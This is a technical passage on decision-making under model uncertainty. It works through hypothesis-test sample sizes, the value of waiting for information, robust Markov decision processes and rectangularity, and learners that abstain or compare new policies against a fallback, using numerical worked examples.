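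The error rate of a test depends on how much data it collects. Tulsiani (2025) sets out the standard theory in *Information and Coding Theory*. A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The best tests use only the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under B divided by their probability under A. No other test can have lower rates of both errors than these tests do.

*Relative entropy* measures how fast the evidence builds up. For models A and B it is

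D(B‖A) = sum over outcomes *x* of P_B(*x*) × log[P_B(*x*) / P_A(*x*)]

D(B‖A) is the average amount by which one observation raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of B to A when B is true. After *n* independent observations, the logarithm averages *n* × D(B‖A) if B is true and −*n* × D(A‖B) if A is true (Blue 2024, *Quantum Relative Entropy*). The two rates usually differ, so it can be easier to confirm a danger than to rule it out, or the reverse.

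*Chernoff information*, C, governs how fast both errors can fall together. With many observations, the error probability of the best test shrinks roughly as e^(−*n*C), where

C = −min over λ between 0 and 1 of log[ sum over *x* of P_A(*x*)^λ × P_B(*x*)^(1−λ) ]

Both quantities are zero if the models predict the same observations, in which case no amount of data will help.

Suppose A predicts that a procedure fails in 0.1 per cent of trials and B predicts 0.2 per cent. Then D(B‖A) is about 0.00039 per trial in natural logarithms. An agent that starts at *p* = 0.04 needs a likelihood ratio of about 2 before it hedges and 14.4 before it abstains. If B is true, the average log ratio reaches those thresholds after about 1,800 and 6,900 trials respectively. But at 6,900 trials the standard deviation of the log ratio is about as large as its mean, so an agent that stopped there would often be wrong.

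To keep each kind of error at 5 per cent, the agent can use an approximation that Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* describes for counts of events. The square root of such a count is roughly normal with a variance of 1/4, which makes its standard deviation 0.5 whatever the rate. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. After *n* trials, the expected square roots under the two models are √(0.001*n*) and √(0.002*n*), which differ by 0.0131√*n*.
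2. For a 5 per cent error on each side, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations from each of them, so the gap must be 2 × 1.645 × 0.5 = 1.645.
3. Setting 0.0131√*n* equal to 1.645 gives *n* of about 15,800, or roughly 16,000 trials.

The agent should expect about 16 failures during the trials if A is true and 32 if B is true, and the cut-off is about 23. The cruder estimate log(1/0.05)/C gives about 35,000 trials, more than twice as many, because e^(−*n*C) describes how fast the error eventually falls and leaves out constant factors.

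The number of failures matters more than the number of trials. If both rates were ten times lower, the agent would need 160,000 trials but would still see about 16 or 32 failures. Rates that lie close together are much harder to separate, and telling 0.1 per cent from 0.11 per cent takes about 1.1 million trials. A clean record is also weaker evidence than people tend to think. The *rule of three*, explained by Columbia University, puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, so it takes about 3,000 clean trials to get that limit down to 0.1 per cent.

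At *p* = 0.04, a test with a 5 per cent error rate is worth 2.94 to the expected-utility agent, or less than 0.0002 per trial over 16,000 trials. Even if failures were the only loss from testing, the agent would expect about 16.4 of them, so the test would be worth running only if the loss from each failure were below about 0.18. A common reason that no experiment is affordable in real problems is that the models disagree about rare failures, which the agent can count only by letting them happen.

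### What a low prior does to the sample size

Formulas for large samples leave out the prior. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) show in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that this omission can mislead an agent with a limited budget. In their example, one model allows no failures, the other has a small failure rate, and the agent wants an error probability equal to a tenth of the less probable model's prior.

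With a prior of 4 per cent and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, about 2,300 trials are enough if the model with failures is the improbable one. If the failure-free model is the improbable one, the agent needs about 5,500, because the clean record must first overcome a strong expectation of failures. The standard large-sample formula, based on error rates, does not distinguish between these cases. For the general problem, Pensia and colleagues give a formula that is correct up to a constant factor. For sufficiently small error probabilities, *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives explicit bounds on the required number that differ by a factor of about four. These bounds are precise enough to rule out some tests as infeasible, but not to decide borderline cases.

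A test can be worth running even if it makes the agent wrong more often. At *p* = 0.04, an agent that ignored all evidence and always guessed A would be wrong 4 per cent of the time, while a test that errs 5 per cent of the time under each model would be wrong 5 per cent of the time. Yet the test is worth 2.94, because acting when B is true loses 90 and abstaining when A is true loses only 10. Someone who chooses a sample size by overall accuracy may therefore reject a worthwhile test.

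### When it is rational to stop learning

An agent that faces the same decision repeatedly can learn from its own results, but without paying for a separate test it may never discover the truth. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed this for a seller that doesn't know how demand responds to its price and must choose from a finite list of prices. The seller may never learn what demand is, even if it follows the best possible policy, taking the value of future information into account. It is like a gambler at a slot machine with two arms whose odds are unknown (the "two-armed bandit" of the title). After enough bad luck with one arm, the gambler may sensibly give it up for good, even if it is the better arm.

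Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the problem more generally, for an agent that can give up reward now for information that may increase its rewards later. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, though not always to the truth. Whether the best policy leads to complete learning depends on the case.

Abstention in the worked case has exactly the feature that makes this possible. It pays zero under both models, so an agent that abstains observes nothing that could change its mind. Suppose there is no hedge, the harm is reversible, and a single action reveals the true model. Let the agent discount each round by 10 per cent relative to the one before, so that 10 per round for ever is worth 100 today. Trying the action once is then worth

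100(1 − *p*) − 90*p*

which is positive if *p* is below about 0.53. An agent that starts at 0.6 abstains in the first round, learns nothing and abstains for ever. If A is true, it gives up 10 in every round and never finds out. It has made no mistake by its own standards, because its expected loss from trying was 14.

Impatience widens the trap. If a payoff lost half its value with each round of delay, the agent would try the action only if *p* were below 0.18. Irreversible harm also widens it. If one bad action caused a loss of 90 in every round from then on, trying the action at the original discount rate would be worth 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, and the threshold would fall to 0.1, the same as for a single decision.

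Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that an agent can come as close as it likes to the best attainable value and still learn everything the data can reveal. Under other policies that come equally close, it never learns this. In the example at *p* = 0.6, the agent could escape the trap by waiting 44 rounds and then trying the action, which would lower the present value by only about 0.14. The reduction is this small only because the agent counts a loss in round 45 at about 1 per cent of its face value. Anyone exposed to the action in that round would still face a 60 per cent chance of losing 90. For an agent deciding about harm to other people, a small discounted loss is a poor reason to experiment.

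### Why doubt about models favours familiar actions

The agents in these examples maximise expected utility, so they can get stuck without being averse to ambiguity. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) shows how ambiguity aversion makes this easier. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, everyone does what seems best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

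In their main example, a player can take a safe payoff a little above 1 or play one of two guessing games against an opponent drawn from a large population. The low-stakes game pays 2 for correctly guessing heads or tails and 1 for a wrong guess, while the high-stakes game pays 4 and 0. A player who has played the low-stakes game for years knows that opponents choose heads half the time, so the game pays 1.5 on average. But the player has no data on opponents in the high-stakes game.

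An expected-utility player would switch to the high-stakes game. Whatever probability the player gives to heads, one of the two guesses has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the game is worth at least 2. A player who is sufficiently averse to ambiguity may stay in the low-stakes game, because either guess in the high-stakes game could pay 0. With the smooth model's φ(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*), the player can stay in the low-stakes game once α reaches about 0.26. If the safe payoff is 1.25, the player can also keep choosing it once α reaches about 2.4.

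Battigalli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when players can observe their own payoffs. Every self-confirming equilibrium remains one when ambiguity aversion increases, and new ones may appear. This happens because experience removes the ambiguity about the familiar action but not about the others, so stronger aversion lowers only the scores of untried actions.

The theorem shows which habits can persist, but it doesn't predict which ones people will fall into. If players learn the same amount about their opponents whatever they do, the familiar action loses its advantage and only the ordinary equilibria remain. The advantage also disappears if players can commit to a random choice. A player who lets a coin choose between heads and tails in the high-stakes game has an expected payoff of at least 2 whatever the opponents do, so has no reason to stay with the alternatives.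 The players also care only about the payoff from the current round, unlike those of Easley and Kiefer, who would sometimes experiment to improve their payoffs in later rounds.

The main lesson for a cautious agent is that it can correct excessive caution over time if its fallback policy produces evidence about the contested action. Without that evidence, the fallback will look as good after twenty years as it did at the start, and the agent shouldn't treat its long record as evidence that the alternative is worse.

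### Waiting for information that arrives unbought

Sometimes an agent gets information without running a test, perhaps because somebody else is doing the research. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this possibility strengthens the case for delaying an irreversible action, even for an agent with no aversion to risk or ambiguity. Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

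Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the argument in a model with two periods, which the worked case fits easily. Suppose the action brings a certain gain of 1 this year, followed by +10 or −90 next year, and cannot be undone. At *p* = 0.04 the agent can compare three values:

- Acting now is worth 1 + 6 = 7.
- Waiting a year and then choosing without new information is worth 6.
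- Waiting a year and learning the true model before choosing is worth 9.6.

An agent that overlooks the coming information compares 7 with 6 and acts, when it should compare 7 with 9.6 and wait. The difference between the value of waiting with information and waiting without it, 3.6, is the *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a tax that would lead an agent ignoring future information to the right decision. An agent that has already counted the information properly must not add the quasi-option value again.

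*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) examines the difference between the quasi-option value and the value of information in the whole problem. In this example, the information raises the value of the best available plan from 7 to 9.6. The gain is only 2.6 because waiting means giving up this year's gain of 1.

If the gain this year were 4, acting now would be worth 10, more than waiting. The case for delay is also weaker if the information may not come. If it arrives within the year with probability *r*, waiting is worth 6 + 3.6*r*, which exceeds 7 only if *r* is above about 28 per cent. An official who proposes to wait for better evidence should therefore state where it will come from and how likely it is to arrive in time.

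Guidance on cost-benefit analysis from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, likewise requires all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the action in this example were reversible, the agent could take this year's gain, learn the truth and withdraw before the loss, so it would only give up 1 by waiting. If the agent will learn nothing, it gives up the same 1 by waiting, with no benefit.

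The hardest case is when only the action itself produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this *dependent learning* and agree with their critics that it strengthens the case for doing at least some of the action. Their example is oil off the California coast, where companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is any. They contrast this with the medicinal value of wild plants, which biologists can study without clearing any land. They think uncertainty about environmental damage can usually be studied without taking the action, but they offer this as a judgement rather than a measured result.

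When learning is dependent, the value of a plan also varies with how much of the action the agent must take to learn. Suppose that doing 5 per cent of it this year reveals the true model, and that gains and losses are proportional to its size. The pilot gains 0.05 this year and risks a loss of 4.5 under B, so the plan is worth 0.05 + 9.6 − 0.18 = 9.47, compared with 7 for acting fully at once. But if even a small pilot causes the whole loss of 90 when B is true, the plan is worth only 0.05 + 9.6 − 3.6 = 6.05, and acting fully is better. A pilot is useful when a smaller trial reduces the harm but not the information. An invasive species or a leaked secret can do its full damage after a single small release, so shrinking the pilot may not make it safe.

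## Algorithms that plan against the worst model, and what is proved about them

The worked case involves a single choice, but many agents make a series of choices, each of which affects the situation they face next. An agent that uses maximin must then compute a whole policy. Whether it can do so, and how pessimistic that policy is, depends on the shape of its credible set.

### Markov decision processes

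A *Markov decision process* is the standard description of a series of choices. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, where a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t* for some discount factor γ below 1.

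If the agent knows the transition probabilities P, it can use the *Bellman equation*:

v(*s*) = max over *a* of { sum over *s′* of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [r(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γv(*s′*)] }

Here v(*s*) is the value of starting in state *s* and choosing well from then on. The agent guesses v for every state, calculates the right-hand side, takes the result as its new guess and repeats. The largest error shrinks by at least the factor γ on every pass. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises.

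In the *robust* problem the agent has a credible set 𝒫 of transition probabilities instead of one, and it solves

max over policies π of { min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) }

where R is the expected discounted total. Theorists often describe this as a game in which the agent announces a policy and an imagined opponent then picks the worst model for it. The opponent is only an aid to calculation, and nobody need actually wish the agent harm.

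*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) traces the approach to a 1973 paper by Jay Satia and Roy Lave. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed that an agent can solve the problem efficiently if its credible set has a particular structure.

### One pass of the robust Bellman equation

Their method adds a minimum to the Bellman equation:

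v(*s*) = max over *a* of { min over P in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of { sum over *s′* of P(*s′*) × [r(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γv(*s′*)] } }

𝒫(*s*, *a*) contains every set of next-state probabilities that the credible set allows for that state and action.

Suppose an agent manages a system that is intact at first. In each round it can take a contested action, which earns 10, or use its fallback policy, which earns 4. The contested action ruins the system with probability *q*, and a ruined system earns nothing more. The candidate models put *q* anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, and γ is 0.9. If the agent starts with a guess of 0 for both states, the first pass gives an intact system a value of 10. The second pass goes as follows:

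1. A ruined system is worth 0 and an intact one 10, so the worst value of *q* for the contested action is 20 per cent.
2. The contested action is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 17.2.
3. The fallback is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.
4. The larger number, 17.2, becomes the new value of an intact system.

After two passes, the contested action is still better than the fallback because two passes cover only two rounds. Later passes raise the value of an intact system, so the agent has more to lose, and from the tenth pass onwards the fallback is better. The value settles at 40.

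The robust policy is therefore to always use the fallback. If *q* is 20 per cent, this is worth 4.3 more than always taking the contested action, which yields about 35.7. If *q* is 1 per cent, the fallback is worth 51.7 less than the contested action. The calculation does not depend on how probable each value of *q* is.

### Letting the worst happen separately in each state

That example had only one uncertain transition. When there are several, the robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in each state. This is correct only if the imagined opponent can choose the worst transition in each state independently of its choices in other states, an assumption called *rectangularity*. Grand-Clément gives an equivalent condition, that any model combining the transitions for some states from one credible model with the rest from another must also be in the credible set.

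Suppose a plan has two steps and works only if both succeed.

| Model | First step succeeds | Second step succeeds | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Combination allowed by rectangularity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The plan has a 0.8 probability of success under both A and B. An agent that works backwards with the robust Bellman equation takes the lowest probability of success for the second step and then the lowest for the first, and gets 0.64, even if A and B are the only models it has listed. If success is worth 10 and declining is worth 7, the agent declines, although going ahead has the higher expected value under both models.

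The gap grows with the length of the plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps. Nine are certain to succeed and one succeeds with probability 0.8, but any of the ten could be the uncertain one. The plan succeeds with probability 0.8 under every model, but the rectangular calculation gives 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11.

The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, because the rectangular value never exceeds the true worst case (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024, *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*). The lower figure can also be the right one. If the agent estimated each step from separate data, both estimates could be too high, and a model with 0.8 at each step would belong in the credible set. The rectangularity assumption is much harder to defend when the models are rival explanations of one failure, like the crane panel's eight hypotheses, because evidence for one is evidence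 against the others.

Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui used the stronger of two versions of rectangularity, in which the opponent chooses separately for every action as well as every state. For example, suppose a room has two doors, one leading to a prize and the other to nothing, and the two models disagree about which is which. An agent that tosses a coin has a 50 per cent chance of the prize under either model. Under the stronger version, the opponent can put nothing behind both doors, so the guaranteed chance falls to zero.

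In the weaker version the opponent must choose one model for the whole room, so tossing a coin still helps, and the best policy may have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with only two states and two actions, the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73 per cent. Goyal and Grand-Clément credit this version to Epstein and Schneider's 2003 work, and report that Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm for it in 2013.

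If the credible set is also convex, meaning that it contains every model between any two of its members, the best robust policy needs no memory and is also an ordinary best policy for one model in the set. The agent therefore behaves as if it were certain of a single pessimistic model, which may combine parts of different models in a way nobody proposed, like the bottom row of the table.

### Rectangularity and reversed plans

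Epstein and Schneider wanted to prevent worst-case agents from reversing their plans, a behavior that Al-Najjar and Weinstein later criticized. An example from Grand-Clément shows how rectangularity prevents it. An agent will face one of two situations with equal probability, and it knows nothing about a number *p* that affects both. In the first situation, its best action earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − *p*. In the second, it can abstain and get 0, or take a bet that wins 1 with probability *p* and loses 1 otherwise.

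Before the agent knows which situation it will face, its best plan is to take the bet half the time. A high *p* helps it in the second situation and hurts it in the first, and the two effects cancel, so the plan's expected payoff is 0.25 whatever *p* is. Abstaining guarantees only 0. If the agent then finds itself in the second situation, the first no longer offsets the effect of *p*. The bet could be a certain loss, so the agent abandons its plan and abstains.

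Under rectangularity, *p* could differ between the two situations. The bet would then hedge nothing, and the agent would plan to abstain from the beginning. It would be consistent, but it would lose a guarantee of 0.25 that is available if *p* is a single number.

Grand-Clément proves that if a convex set of models is not rectangular, then for some rewards and discount factor, no single policy is best from every starting point. In those cases, the best action now can depend on where the agent might have started, and a better planning algorithm can't change that.

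### Policies with memory

Suppose the agent returns to the room with two doors repeatedly, and the prize is always behind the same door. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin on every visit. With γ = 0.9 and a prize of 1 available on every second step, this is worth 2.37. A policy with memory can toss a coin on the first visit, learn from the result which door has the prize, and use that door from then on. This is worth 4.29 under either model, close to the 4.74 available to an agent that knows the right door from the start.

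Two models are enough to produce this result, which Grand-Clément uses to show that robust policies may need memory. Only one state is uncertain, so the set satisfies the weaker version of rectangularity, but it isn't convex. If the agent adds all the models in between, the set includes one in which each door leads to the prize half the time. Under that model no policy is worth more than 2.37, and memory doesn't help. An agent that adds the models between its hypotheses to make the mathematics easier may therefore plan as if it could learn nothing.

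### How hard the general problem is

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be *NP-hard*. This means no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Grand-Clément adapts a proof from Joel Goh and colleagues that relates the question to a problem about routes. In the proof, *n* towns are joined by one-way roads, and the agent makes no choices but earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The opponent sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of arriving in each town from all the others must also add up to 1. This condition links the probabilities for different towns and prevents the average time between visits home from exceeding *n* steps. The opponent can make every return home take exactly *n* steps only if some route visits every town once and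 then returns. An algorithm that computed the worst case could therefore determine whether such a route exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

An agent with a short list of models avoids this difficulty, because it can find a policy's worst case under eight models with eight ordinary calculations. Finding the best policy can still be hard. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) examines a simple robust problem in which evaluating a policy is quick, but finding the best policy that depends only on the current state and time is NP-hard, whether or not the policy can be randomised. Methods that improve a randomised policy in small steps can also get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist.

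Planning can still be hard with rectangular transitions if the models are linked in another way. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) considers an agent that is also unsure of its costs, where the possible costs form a finite list of scenarios and each scenario sets the costs for every state. Even finding a policy within a small fixed margin of the best is then NP-hard.

These theorems describe how the effort grows in the worst instances, so an agent with two models and a dozen states can often just search. The theorems also explain why rectangularity remains so common despite the 0.64 problem. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular after adding all the models in between.

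### Sets that tie the states together

Researchers have looked for credible sets that rule out unrealistic combinations but remain easy to work with. One approach is a *factor model*, in which a few underlying factors drive all the transitions:

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = sum over *i* of u_*i*(*s*, *a*) × w_*i*(*s′*)

Each factor w_*i* is an uncertain probability distribution over next states, and the weights u_*i* are known. The opponent can choose each factor independently of the others, but cannot choose transitions separately for two states that depend on the same factor. Goh and colleagues had already used this model for health care decisions and shown how to find the worst case for a given policy. Goyal and Grand-Clement proved that an agent can also compute the best robust policy efficiently, and that this policy needs neither memory nor randomisation. They said the model is much less conservative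 than rectangular sets.

Grand-Clément and colleagues later found that this advantage is mostly illusory. The method requires that rewards do not depend on the next state, and in that case every memoryless policy has the same worst-case value under the factor set as under the smallest rectangular set containing the factor set. This is because the worst version of a factor is the one that makes valuable next states least likely, and that version is the same whichever state the agent is in. An opponent who could choose separately in every state would therefore make the same choices.

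So the factor model cannot close the gap between the coupled and rectangular values in the two-step example. Any improvement over another rectangular set must come from excluding more models, not from coupling the states.

A model called *lightning does not strike twice* does repair it. The agent has a baseline model, and the opponent may depart from it at most *k* times. Suppose a plan has two steps, both certain to succeed under the baseline, and *k* = 1, so the opponent may lower one step's success probability to 0.8. Working backwards, the agent values reaching the second step at 0.8 if the opponent has not yet interfered, and at 1 if it has. Interfering at the first step gives the plan a success probability of 0.8 × 1, and waiting gives 1 × 0.8. The worst case is therefore 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 with ten steps.

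The calculation stays manageable because the agent adds only the number of departures so far to its description of the state. But Grand-Clément asks how an agent that observes only a sequence of states could know that number. A step with a 20 per cent chance of failing usually succeeds, and the agent can't tell from the success that the step could have failed. Shie Mannor and colleagues extended the idea in 2016 to *k-rectangular* sets, where the agent keeps track of which models remain possible for the states it has yet to visit. That version also assumes that the agent observes the opponent's past choices.

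Another approach limits the total error across all states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers sets of models within a fixed Lp distance of a baseline and shows that the general hardness result for evaluating a policy does not apply to them. A total limit suits the two-step example well, because an opponent who uses the whole limit on one step cannot add any error on the other.

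### Averaging over a list of models

An agent that is willing to put weights on its models can maximise the average instead of the minimum. In 2021 Lauren Steimle, David Kaufman and Brian Denton called this a *multi-model Markov decision process*. They had in mind decisions such as when to prescribe drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, where published models of heart risk conflict. The agent chooses one policy to maximise

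W(π) = sum over models *m* of λ_*m* × R(π, P_*m*)

where λ_*m* is the weight on model *m*, for example its posterior probability.

To get W right, the agent has to evaluate its policy under each model separately. Averaging the transition probabilities first and then solving one ordinary problem gives the wrong value, because the averaged model treats the steps as independent when a weak first step implies a strong second one. In the two-step example, averaging gives each step a 0.9 chance of success and the plan a chance of 0.81, although the plan's chance is 0.8 under both models. The error is still small with ten steps, where the averaged model gives about 0.82 and the rectangular calculation gives 0.11.

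Steimle and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard in this problem too, so giving up worst-case planning does not remove the computational difficulty. It does remove the need to randomise, at least over a fixed number of steps. With equal weights on the two door models, always choosing the left door gets the same score as tossing a coin, even though it earns nothing if the prize is on the right.

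An agent that also updates its weights as it goes can do better than any fixed rule, but it must then plan for every belief it might form as well as every state it might reach, which is harder still in general.

### Penalising models by their distance from a baseline

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two economists who brought ideas from engineering into the study of monetary policy, avoid a sharp boundary around the credible set. In *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), they let the opponent choose any model Q but charge for its distance from a baseline P₀:

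max over π of { min over Q of { E_Q[V] + θD(Q‖P₀) } }

V is the agent's total payoff under policy π, and D is relative entropy, the measure of how quickly data would separate two models. The number θ sets the charge. This is a special case of the rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use against misspecification, with a single listed model. The inner minimum has an exact solution:

−θ log E_P₀[exp(−V/θ)]

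If θ is very large, departures from the baseline are penalised so heavily that the agent maximises expected value under the baseline. As θ approaches zero, the agent considers only the worst outcome that has nonzero probability under the baseline.

In the worked case, suppose the baseline gives model B a probability of 4 per cent. With θ = 50, acting scores −1.4, hedging 2.65 and abstaining 0, so the agent hedges. The model the opponent chooses raises the probability of harm to about 24 per cent if the agent acts, but only to 4.7 per cent if it hedges, because hedging leaves much less harm to exploit.

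For other values of θ, the agent chooses as it would under the smooth ambiguity model in the earlier comparison, since the formula is the same with α = 1/θ. No model suddenly enters or leaves the calculation, so a small change in the probability of B never makes the score jump. The relative entropy of a whole path is the expected sum of the relative entropies of its steps, so an opponent that makes every step worse incurs a penalty at every step, and the agent can work backwards one step at a time.

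The method has two weaknesses for an agent unsure which model is true. If the baseline gives an outcome zero probability, the penalty on any model that allows that outcome is infinite, so the method does not protect the agent against dangers the baseline excludes. The formula also treats chance the same as doubt about which model is true, so the scores would not change if the 4 per cent were a well-established accident rate. To be cautious only about doubt, an agent would need to treat the two separately, as the smooth model does by first averaging over chance within each model.

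### When the credible set changes

All these calculations start from a given credible set. Grand-Clément points out that if the agent constructs that set from data by a method that includes the true model 95 per cent of the time, the robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case value with at least 95 per cent probability. That guarantee covers one set and one plan. An agent that constructs a new set every month needs all of its sets to include the true model, which is a stronger requirement.

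The simplest way to use new data is to shrink the set of models and solve the problem again. In the room with two doors, an agent that does this tosses a coin once, eliminates a model and uses the right door from then on. This can fail if the room also has a third door that always leads to a prize of 0.6 and reveals nothing about the others. If the agent considers only memoryless policies each time it solves the problem, it values the third door at 2.84 and tossing a coin at 2.37, so it chooses the third door, learns nothing and makes the same choice forever. A policy that tries one of the uncertain doors first and remembers the result is worth 4.29 under both models.

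This is the trap of the agent that stops learning, but here a poor planning method causes it. Maximin itself favours the policy with memory when the credible set contains only the two original models. It favours the third door if the set also contains the model in which each uncertain door is right half the time.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a more general result for agents judged by their average reward over an unlimited future. It shows that any learning algorithm can be turned into an optimal robust policy if its average shortfall per step, compared with the best policy for the true model, shrinks to zero. This holds even if the credible set isn't rectangular.

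The result depends on the agent being able to recover from what it tries. In the earlier example of the intact system, one unlucky trial reduces the reward to zero in every later round, whatever the agent learns afterwards. A long-run average also gives no weight to harm done while the agent is finding out which model is true, provided the harm eventually stops.

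## Proofs about abstaining, falling back and asking for help

An agent that cannot undo its mistakes can't learn by trying everything. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two environments. In one, action *a* earns 1 in every round, but taking action *b* even once reduces all later rewards to 0. In the other, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will do badly in at least one of them, whatever rule it follows.

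This agent has no way to abstain. Theorists who want to prove a guarantee usually add one, but their assumptions about it differ. A *null action* lets the agent do nothing, which is assumed to be harmless and to yield zero whichever model is true. A *fallback policy* may do badly under some models, but the agent knows how to carry it out and only has to avoid doing worse than that policy. A *mentor* is a person or trusted system that chooses the action when the agent asks. The guarantees also depend on whether the agent learns anything by abstaining.

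### Learners that answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning called KWIK. The learner receives inputs one at a time, possibly from an adversary. For each input, it must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know", in which case it observes the output, perhaps with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must never make an inaccurate prediction, and the number of times it answers "I don't know" must stay below a fixed bound.

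If the learner has a finite list of hypotheses and there is no noise, it can meet this standard as follows:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits all the observations so far.
2. If the remaining hypotheses agree about the new input, give their shared prediction.
3. If they disagree, answer "I don't know", observe the output and delete every hypothesis that got it wrong.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with *N* hypotheses abstains at most *N* − 1 times. The limit is one for the two models in the worked case and seven for the crane panel's eight hypotheses. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One of the regular customers starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten customers, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner abstains at most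 89 times, although the customers can form 1,024 groups.

Harsanyi objected that maximin lets a very unlikely possibility determine the choice. This objection is much weaker here, because a false hypothesis, however improbable, adds at most one abstention before the observation that follows eliminates it.

But this depends on the agent seeing the right answer after it abstains. In the worked case abstaining reveals nothing, so an agent could answer "I don't know" forever. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as a special case of its own problem in which errors incur infinite loss, abstaining incurs finite loss and the learner sees the answer in every round. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) generalises KWIK and keeps its rule that the learner gets feedback only when it abstains. It contrasts this with other work in which the learner gets feedback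 only when it does not abstain. A wildlife manager who declines to try a new strategy usually gets no feedback on it unless someone else tries it.

Noise makes the bound much larger. To estimate an unknown probability to within ε, the learner in Li and colleagues' paper needs

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

observations. For a margin of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, that is about 740. To separate failure rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent it would need a margin of 0.05 percentage points, and about 7.4 million observations. The earlier calculation for the same two rates gave 16,000. The KWIK formula is so much more demanding because it has to work for every possible probability, including those near one half, where chance variation is greatest.

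Even without noise, a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain very often. Suppose there are *n* features, and the right answer is "yes" only if certain ones are all present. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most *n* + 1 times. A KWIK learner may have to abstain about 2^(*n*/2) times. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions.

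Li and colleagues designed KWIK to help agents explore. In their main example, an agent repeatedly travels through a network and has learned from experience that the middle route costs 13. A learner that fits a plausible formula to its data estimates the top route at 14 and never tries it, although the true cost is 12. A KWIK learner detects that its data don't determine the cost of the top route, so it provisionally assumes a low cost and tries the route. This is sensible if a bad route only wastes a trip, but if an untried route might be a trap, the agent should stay away. KWIK detects the uncertainty in both cases, and the agent needs a separate reason to explore or to abstain.

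The guarantee also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. If it isn't, the remaining hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer and the learner will give it with confidence. Li and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

### Comparing a new policy with the fallback

An agent with a fallback policy can adopt the more modest goal of changing policy only if the new one is sure to do at least as well. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a new policy that meets this condition *safe*. Under the usual test, the agent switches if the new policy's worst case across the credible set is at least as good as the fallback's best case.

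This test is too strict because it can use a different model for each policy. In one of their examples, the agent first reaches a state it understands and then one it doesn't. The new policy and the fallback do the same thing in the second state, which brings either +10 or −10, depending on which model is true. The new policy also gains 1 in the first state, so it earns 11 or −9 in total, while the fallback earns 10 or −10. The usual test compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the fallback's best, +10, and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 under both models. Even the fallback fails the test against itself, because −10 is less than +10.

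Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies under the same model and look for the worst difference:

max over policies π of { min over models P in 𝒫 of [R(π, P) − R(π_B, P)] }

Here π_B is the fallback and R is the expected discounted total. The result is never negative, because the agent can always keep the fallback, which scores zero. If the true model is in the credible set, the chosen policy is safe.

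The best policy under this rule may have to randomise. In another of their examples, the agent can either keep the fallback's first action and improve the next one, or switch to a different first action.

| Policy | Payoff, model 1 | Payoff, model 2 | Gain over fallback, model 1 | Gain over fallback, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refine | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
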